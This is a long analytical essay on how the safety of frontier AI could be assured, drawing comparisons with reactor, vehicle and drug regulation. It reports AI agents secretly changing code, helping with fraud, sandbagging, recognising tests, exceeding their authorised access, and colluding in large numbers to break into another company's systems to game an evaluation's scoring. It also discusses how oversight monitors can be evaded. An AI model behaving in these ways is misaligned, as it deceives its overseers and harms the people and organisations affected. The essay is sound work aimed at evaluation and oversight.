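The argument is persuasive about total accident rates and fits the history of risk assessment well, but it is weaker against the more limited claims that regulators usually accept. Engineers using a cooling code only have to show that the fuel stays below a certain temperature if a pipe breaks, not that the reactor will almost never melt, and they can compare the predicted temperature with experiments. Reactor parts also have long service records, even though whole reactors do not, but those records provide little information about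 unexpected ways the parts might fail together.

Even stable designs need a model-based argument, because someone has to judge whether an old record applies to a changed aircraft. Downer acknowledges that no rule can perfectly define a "light modification". The Boeing 737 had been in service for decades when the company introduced the 737 MAX with new flight-control software. Earlier 737s had never carried that software, so their record could not show that it was safe. The software contributed to two fatal crashes within five months.

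Taken strictly, Downer's position would also make it impossible to justify the first example of anything very dangerous. The artificial pancreas suggests a way to avoid this problem for products whose failures are small and reversible. Its developers moved from simulation to a few closely watched patients, then to a larger trial, so they built up a service record while errors could do only limited harm. A reactor operator can also raise the power in stages, but cannot safely learn about meltdowns by experiencing them.

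## The evidence now offered for the safety of frontier AI

AI companies can also start small by letting their own staff use a new system before customers do. But they have to rule out a catastrophe before it happens, so some of them now publish arguments that one is unlikely. One of the most detailed is the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), released in August by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude systems. It is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

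### Anthropic's claim

The report's most formal argument concerns misalignment. Anthropic uses this word for processing inside an AI system that a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the system. The fear is that a misaligned system with access to an organisation's computers could tamper with the organisation's work, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely. The argument does not cover honest mistakes.

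Anthropic concluded that this risk was low as of 15 July 2026. The conclusion covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable system for internal use, which Anthropic calls Model 2. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic splits the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

It rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or harm | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
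|---|---|---|
| Already known | Occurs, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The layout resembles a probabilistic risk assessment and has the same weakness, since the total leaves out any danger that nobody listed. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in software and a system that copies itself to outside computers, and considers the list sufficient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that Anthropic prepared for exactly those eight dangers, so its readiness for them is weak evidence that it could handle one it had not foreseen.

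Several of the claims also depend on the premise that the systems are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If a system would have to misbehave 50 times to cause a catastrophe, and monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that all 50 go undetected is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If there is also a 5% chance that the system can hide this kind of behaviour completely, the total rises to about 5.5%, and more monitoring of the same type hardly lowers it. The same common-cause problem made early reactor estimates too optimistic.

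Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. The adjustment works like a safety margin, although no calculation determines its size.

### METR's tentative agreement

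METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the systems' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to make a system behave as its developer intends. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

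The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to rely on the company's account of its own tests and monitoring. Examples that appear only in the internal version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

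In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. If a conclusion is right for reasons the argument leaves out, the argument is a poor guide to when the conclusion will stop being true.

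METR later gained much better access. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they published. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's systems had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

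Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

### Direct tests and the inferences added to them

Some of the evidence from Anthropic and METR comes from direct tests of AI systems. In a capability evaluation, researchers set a task and record whether the system completes it. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested the system on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that no public system had completed in METR's evaluations, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success.

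In red-teaming, testers create situations likely to provoke bad behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in high-stakes simulations. They saw agents secretly change code, help users commit fraud and mislabel transcripts to influence later outcomes. The simulations show that current systems can behave in these ways, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

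Researchers can also examine real use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR graded incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's boundaries and how deceptive it was.

None of these tests includes the outcome of concern, so the rest of the case consists of inferences. Anthropic reasons from earlier Claude systems to newer ones with similar training, and from experiments in which its researchers deliberately trained systems to be misaligned. The resulting misbehaviour was not subtle, so Anthropic expects to notice accidental misalignment on the same scale. This is an extrapolation, because accidental misalignment could be subtler than the deliberate kind. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after a serious incident with OpenAI's agents in July.

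Anthropic also infers that sabotage is probably absent because it has detected none. This inference is only as strong as the company's ability to detect sabotage, and its record of detection is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude systems gained unauthorised access to real computers. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic began looking only after the events at OpenAI.

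Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring about that kind of incident, but the filter did not screen for sabotage without internet access. Claude also belonged to the same family as the systems under investigation, so it could miss the same problems they would.

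Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months.

### The inability argument

METR's agreement therefore depended mainly on what the systems could not do. Researchers call this an inability argument. Anthropic made one explicitly in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the system could not undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because the system was unreliable on complex tasks. For its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined more specific abilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing the steps down.

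The argument has three premises:

1. The tests cover the tasks that a system would have to perform to cause the catastrophe.
2. The testers drew out the system's full ability on those tasks.
3. Real use adds nothing decisive, such as better tools or many more attempts.

If all three are true, the system cannot cause the catastrophe, whatever its goals. That is a great advantage, because nobody can yet measure an AI system's goals reliably. The argument can also require less testing, because if every route to the catastrophe includes a step that the system cannot perform, testers need to examine only that step.

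The first premise has become harder to support as AI systems have improved. Most safety tests are designed to detect success, but showing that a system is unable to do something requires evidence that it fails. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, testers learn only that it is at least capable enough to do those tasks. METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with its 38 tasks, and said it would need more hard ones. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability also no longer distinguish between its strongest systems.

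METR instead judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. It concluded that the system probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This forecast is reasonable, but it extrapolates from a trend and is not a measurement, as a failed test would be.

The second premise concerns elicitation, which means getting a system to show its full ability. Performance depends on the system's instructions, tools and computing power, so a hurried tester can easily underestimate it. In cybersecurity evaluations, testers routinely remove one obstacle by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests in released systems. A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a system deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic responds that its systems are bad at hiding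 their reasoning and disguising their actions. But that finding also comes from evaluations, and a system able to sandbag could have done badly in those too. A good counterargument is that developers train their systems intensively to succeed at similar tasks, so a system that held back during training would be under constant pressure to change.

The third premise can fail simply because users make more attempts than testers do. Suppose a system succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts will see no successes about 90% of the time, and can then claim only that the success rate is below 3%, by the 3/n rule. If users make 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Users may also give the system better tools or combine many copies of it.

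Experience after release can make up for some of this. The lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research was useful evidence that it could not, since many users would have profited from automating one and would probably have made it known. The same reasoning is much weaker for Model 2, which only Anthropic uses.

An inability argument is also temporary, because it applies to one system and the tools available at the time, and developers are working hard to remove the inability.

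### When the system recognises the test

A behavioural test is informative only if the system would behave the same way in real use. Test scenarios often contain invented companies, unusually tidy files or an obvious temptation, and an AI system may have learned from its training data what such tests look like.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI systems to tell them apart. The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that if it were given one test and one real case at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both people and AI systems did better with transcripts of agents at work than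 with ordinary chats.

Recognising a test can also change how a system behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the systems often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Both studies predate the systems in Anthropic's August report, so the numbers are out of date, though newer systems are unlikely to be worse at recognising tests.

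Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the system may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, but argues that this only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that the effect would be much larger for a dangerously misaligned system, which is the case that matters. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and a safe system passes 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the assessor's estimate to about 1%. If the dangerous system recognises most tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%. Mowshowitz is right about this, and Anthropic would need evidence about how misaligned systems behave when tested to answer him.

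An evaluation can also go wrong when the system tries too hard to score well. In August 2026 METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the break-in. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Celotex's engineers, by contrast, already knew the pass criteria when they hid fire-resisting boards in a cladding test. If a system behaves well because it expects good behaviour to earn points, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave when it is not being scored.

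A system may also make the opposite mistake and treat real computers as part of an exercise. This makes the four Claude incidents hard to interpret, since Claude had been told it was in a simulation. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%), and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The rate is too high to dismiss as a freak result, but it applies only to that exercise, in which the usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off, and is not an estimate for ordinary use.

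### Safety cases that begin at release

Traditional safety engineers have a more basic complaint about this kind of evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. In established industries, engineers start the case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify a release after the system exists, on the ground that they have looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one step in showing this.

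Feakins and colleagues want developers to first identify hazards, then remove each one if they can, reduce it if they cannot, and record what remains so that a responsible person can decide whether to accept it. For example, a developer cannot remove everything relevant to weapons from the vast amount of text used in training, but it can train the system to refuse dangerous requests, add further training because the first round is imperfect, and document the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues warn that without such a process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document written merely to approve a decision already made.

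They also find faults in individual arguments. One published sketch bases its claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks directly on test results, without explaining why those results support the claim. The second and third premises of the inability argument provide the kind of explanation this sketch lacks.

Feakins and colleagues' own method has difficulties with catastrophic risks. British regulators expect a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to give a risk of unlimited severity, and they propose this principle for dealing with it. That seems to restate the problem, because hardly any cost is grossly disproportionate to an unlimited harm. They also accept that frontier AI lacks the industry standards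 that engineers in other fields use to set detailed safety requirements, and that many quantitative methods may not transfer.

The best defence of the present approach is that developers train an AI system and then have to find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities part by part. The most important evidence therefore does not exist until late in development. A release decision is also a clear point at which a company can still refuse to go ahead.

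That defence is weaker for systems used inside the company. Most of Anthropic's eight pathways could begin there, and Model 2 will never be released publicly, so no release will trigger an assessment. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one system at release. Anthropic's August report takes this approach. It covers a period instead of a single launch, and examines training and monitoring as well as the finished systems.

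The report also contains some of the development history that Feakins and colleagues want. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it discloses that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production training run, and that agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. In other cases, the grading process had access to the system's written reasoning. A system may then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it. These records are honest and valuable, but Anthropic compiled them after the mistakes, whereas engineers who keep a hazard log try to anticipate mistakes.

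Others doubt that safety cases are the right goal for now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents but was giving her own views, says that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to spend less effort checking structured arguments and more on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, test them in varied ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Publishing is hard when the evidence is commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions in November show. Her proposal is compatible with the traditional method, because careful records from the start of training would give investigators much more to examine.

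### European and American requirements

Governments have begun to ask for evidence about frontier AI, but the most detailed requirements are in voluntary agreements. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable systems, signatories must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must set an acceptable level of risk in advance, including a safety margin, and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office when they put a system on the market.

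The code addresses the second premise of the inability argument by requiring evaluators to draw out a system's full abilities and to guard against sandbagging. Companies must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the system is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must keep monitoring the system and update their assessment. But the code sets no common limit on risk, so two companies that test equally well could still accept very different levels of risk.

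The American commitments contain much less about evidence. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can use such standards to check whether a company follows its procedures, but someone also has to establish that the procedures would catch a dangerous system.

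## Whether AI assurance could meet the same conditions

AI developers could meet several of the eight conditions with methods they already have. The condition about direct tests is the hardest to meet, because nobody can stage the worst outcomes and a capable system may notice that it is being tested. The judgements below apply to claims that a general-purpose system will not cause a catastrophe. Narrower claims would meet the conditions more easily.

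| Condition | Met now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of parts or smaller versions | Partly | In principle, if the system can recognise a test |
| A well-understood mechanism | Barely | Practical, since the methods explain only fragments |
| Clear limits on use | Rarely | Commercial, since the product is sold for almost any task |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Partly | Practical, since most thresholds are in words |
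| Margins or further protections | Partly | Attackers adapt, and copies fail together |
| Reviewers able to run their own analysis | In a few cases | Commercial secrecy |
| Feedback from experience in use | For common failures | In principle, for a first catastrophe |
| A regulator able to withdraw acceptance | In some places | Nobody can recall a system that people have downloaded |

### The advantages of testing software copies

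In some ways AI systems are easier to test than anything in the seven cases. Every copy of a system is identical, so testers can examine exactly what will be deployed, whereas two welds or two brick walls never quite match. A tester can also save a system's exact state, change one word of its instructions and run it again. On a hosted service, the developer can log every request.

Copies of an AI system can also work in parallel. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in a million tasks requires 3 million tasks without a failure. If each task lasts ten minutes, 10,000 copies can finish them in 50 hours.

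Those 3 million tasks still have to resemble real use, and someone has to recognise any failures. Even then, the result may be too weak as evidence of safety for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester who sends 1,000 requests and gets no dangerous answer can claim only that the average failure rate is below 0.3%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a sample of that size. An AI system assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Researchers can use those probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer, even if it is one in a million, without waiting for the system to give it. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability,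 p.

Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the largest p. The method converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For many distributions, the share S of requests that score above ψ follows a straight line at the top end:

ln S = a · ψ + b

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to rarer requests. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the worst p by the same proportion. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink to about −2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is a chance of about 1 in 60. The line gives a chance of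 45% for the worst in a billion.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude systems and for versions of both not yet trained as assistants. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities. Larger samples improved the forecasts, and those from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

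Underestimates matter most for safety. The method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its extremes.

A second experiment looked at harmful choices by the system itself. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as an instruction to act as a medical assistant, and asked the system multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 where the small sample contained no case of the system preferring the harmful answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Choosing a harmful answer is also much easier than carrying out the action it describes.

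None of the forecasts covered more than about a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far because the extra distance on a logarithmic graph is small. But the beams that cracked at Northridge were only four times as heavy as the tested ones, which is also a small distance on a logarithmic graph. The small and large samples also came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover new kinds of use or attackers who learn from failed attempts.

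The method is easier to justify for selecting tests. Jones and colleagues used it to decide which of two AI systems should generate attacks within a fixed budget. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the system that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, it was correct 79% of the time.

### Looking inside the system

Knowing the mechanism is most valuable outside the tested range, and that is where AI developers know least. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can interpret the inner workings of large neural networks in causal terms. This is a little too pessimistic, because in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. One route through the network estimated the rough size of the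 sum, and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the system how it had found the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools, so a system's own account is weak evidence of how it works.

The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simplified substitute they traced in place of the network is itself a model and needs validation. They validated parts of it by altering features inside the real network and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Like a separate-effects test of a reactor code, this checks one process at a time.

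Developers can test investigators as well as explanations, by planting a fault in a system and asking them to find it. In another experiment in 2025, Anthropic trained a system to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the system's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send it requests, and failed. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at which all three teams would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. More experiments of this kind would be one of the better ways to turn interpretability into evidence, because they measure the investigators' error rate.

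A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a state, such as lying, from the network's internal activity. It takes little enough compute that a developer can run it on every request. But someone first has to supply labelled examples of lies, and the probe may miss a kind of deception that the examples did not include.

Interpretability can already help investigators decide what to test, but it cannot yet support a claim that a system has no harmful goal. To support that claim, investigators would have to explain nearly all of the relevant processing.

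### A risk assessment for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Probabilistic risk assessment has reached AI too, mostly for misuse by people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a calculation with five steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Estimate the harm from each scenario without help from AI.
3. Measure an AI system's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.
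4. Ask estimators how a system with those scores would change each factor in the scenario, such as the number of attacks or their chance of success.
5. Link the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity depends on others, and draw random values many times to get a range for the total harm.

Suppose that without AI, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. The estimators judge that an AI system would raise the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 30 and the success rate to 1.5%. The expected loss would then be $27 million a year.

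| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Expert judgement |
| Groups, attacks and success rate without AI | Incident records where they exist, otherwise judgement |
| Cost of a successful attack | Mostly records |
| The system's benchmark scores | Direct test |
| Effect of those scores on real attacks | Judgement by human experts or AI systems |

The AI system's own contribution to the risk therefore depends mainly on the last row. A hacking exercise has a known solution and no defenders watching, so the estimator has to guess how much more a higher-scoring system would help a real criminal. If each of the three changed factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the ratio of 2.7 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 22. The errors may well be in the same direction, because the same people estimate all three factors.

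Using AI systems as estimators makes the calculation much easier to repeat, and the study compares their estimates with those of human experts. But several AI systems trained on similar text can share a mistaken belief, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), draws on older work on expert judgement about critical infrastructure, a field with the same problem.

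The NRC's rules of January 1979 would suit this assessment well. Under them, analysts could use it to compare scenarios and decide which defences to strengthen, but not as the main basis for declaring a system safe. Its predictions are easier to check than those of the early reactor studies because cyberattacks happen every day. If it predicts that losses of a certain type will nearly triple, insurers and police can check their records to see whether they do. No such records exist for an AI system that escapes human control.

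### Attackers, shared causes and short product lives

Unlike an earthquake acting on a building, a person trying to misuse an AI system searches for weaknesses. Average failure rates are then misleading, because someone who automates thousands of attempts needs only one success and can then publish the wording that worked. Testers can instead report how much effort went into attacks, for example that skilled attackers failed to break a safeguard in 2,000 hours. The 3/n rule does not apply to that result, because the next attacker may know a trick that the testers did not.

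Using identical copies of an AI system makes testing easier but failures worse. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each fails on one day in 10,000. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and more than ten almost never fail on the same day. If a shared trigger, such as a malicious message on a popular website, causes every failure, all 10,000 fail together on one day in 10,000. The average failure rate is the same in both cases. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July showed that copies can also influence one another. A second AI system from the same family is therefore a poor backup, and a different kind of protection, such as a password that no agent holds, is better.

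A safety margin is hard to define for an AI system. Engineers measure the margin for reactor fuel in degrees, but there is no unit for how far a system is from being able to do a dangerous task. One substitute is to test the system under better conditions than any user could provide. If it still fails with ten times the computing power and tools built for the task, the developer has some protection against small improvements. This test provides no margin if the system succeeds, as the strongest systems now usually do.

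Developers replace their AI systems within months, while airliners of one type fly for decades. Heavy use partly makes up for the short service life. A service that receives a billion requests a day is used more in a week than most products are in their lifetime, so developers can quickly learn about common failures. But in a quarter without a war or a financial panic, no number of requests provides evidence of how the system would behave in one.

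Updates also undermine limits on use. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build products on a system that another company maintains and may change without notice. A hospital's tests of such a product could then suddenly be out of date. European regulators avoided this problem with the Simcyp software by qualifying one version. AI developers could likewise keep a tested version available and unchanged for as long as a safety claim depends on it, though this would delay security fixes.

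The remaining conditions depend more on institutions than on science. METR's staff have shown that a company can let outsiders examine its systems closely, and drug regulators have handled trade secrets for decades. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose system, whereas the American commitments of September 2026 are voluntary. A company can switch off a system it hosts within minutes, far faster than a tower's cladding can be replaced, but it cannot switch off other people's copies of a system whose files it has published.

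### Driving software on simulated roads

Vehicle regulators already accept simulation as part of the safety evidence for driverless cars, which are one kind of learned system. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Showing by road tests alone that a driverless car does at least as well would take about 300 million miles without a death, and in principle the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests after each major software change.

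The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets manufacturers use simulation in the approval of fully automated vehicles if they first show that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can represent, how accurate they are, whether the code is correct, whether the staff can use them properly and whether they suit the purpose. Manufacturers have to verify the code, validate its results against physical tests and describe the uncertainty. According to a recital reproduced in Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), a Norwegian government page on EU law, driverless vehicles have entered the market since 2022 for specific uses and in small series. The Commission last amended the regulation in March 2026.

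The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation applies similar principles: virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life (UN News, 2026). The draft rules call for a safety case instead of a single performance score, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A companion text combines simulation with track tests, road tests and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

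Much of the detail is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the document that will explain how to interpret the rules was still a draft in mid-2026. SAE, an engineering society, had proposed wording that would let an assessor ask for extra scenarios and run tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs records that the open questions at a workshop on the idea included levels of credibility, uncertainty and safety margins. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

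This precedent is closer to AI evaluation than the seven earlier cases. In a driving simulator, the real software makes the decisions and only the road is a model. In many AI evaluations, the real AI system works in an invented office. A car manufacturer can run the same emergency stop on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. The credibility rules suggest a similar check for AI, in which an evaluator could rebuild tasks from real use in the test environment and see whether the system acts the same way. If it does not, the evaluator should not rely on that environment.

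The check works less well for the worst cases. A manufacturer can put a dummy pedestrian in front of a real car, but no evaluator can give an AI system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. A system might behave identically in both settings on ordinary tasks and differently only when misbehaviour would benefit it. Driving is also a single task with a human standard for comparison, and crashes are easy to detect. The vehicle rules show that regulators can accept a learned system whose inner workings nobody fully understands, but not that anyone could do the same for a system with no defined task.

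### AI output as evidence about drugs

The FDA has addressed a different question, which is how far to trust an AI system that produces evidence about something else. It issued *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* as draft guidance in January 2025, and the guidance was still not final by mid-2026, according to Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. The agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left by July, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported doubts about who was now leading its AI work. The subject is familiar to the agency's reviewers, since FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023.

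The draft has seven steps. A company defines the question, the context of use and the risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, reports the results with any departures from the plan, and decides whether the AI system is adequate. The draft rates risk by influence and consequence, as M15 does.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use an AI system to pick out low-risk participants who can go home instead. The system would be the only basis for that decision, and a mistake could be fatal, so influence, consequence and risk are all high. In another example, an AI system checks images of vials for the correct volume, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which reduces the system's influence, and the risk is medium.

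The FDA wants companies to test an AI system on data that its developers did not use in training, for instance from a different clinical trial. Suppose the system in the first example labels 1,000 past patients as low-risk and none of them had the reaction. The upper bound on the reaction rate is then 0.3%. If the new trial sends 500 people home, the company still cannot rule out an expected 1.5 life-threatening reactions outside hospital. The draft lists the company's options for addressing such a gap: add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls such as closer monitoring, change its method, or give up the proposed use.

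When an AI system stays in use, as in drug manufacturing, the FDA also expects the company to monitor its performance and retest it after significant changes. Makers of AI-enabled medical devices can agree on some future changes with the FDA in advance, but Henderson points out that drug companies have no equivalent procedure.

The draft does not address AI systems whose own behaviour is the hazard, but it applies more directly to those that produce evidence about other AI systems. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for serious incidents, Claude strongly influenced the answer, and a missed incident could have had grave consequences. By the FDA's logic, the company should measure how often Claude misses an incident. It could do this by hiding 300 known incidents among the transcripts. If Claude found all of them, the miss rate for incidents of those kinds would be below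 1%.

### Grounds for optimism and for doubt

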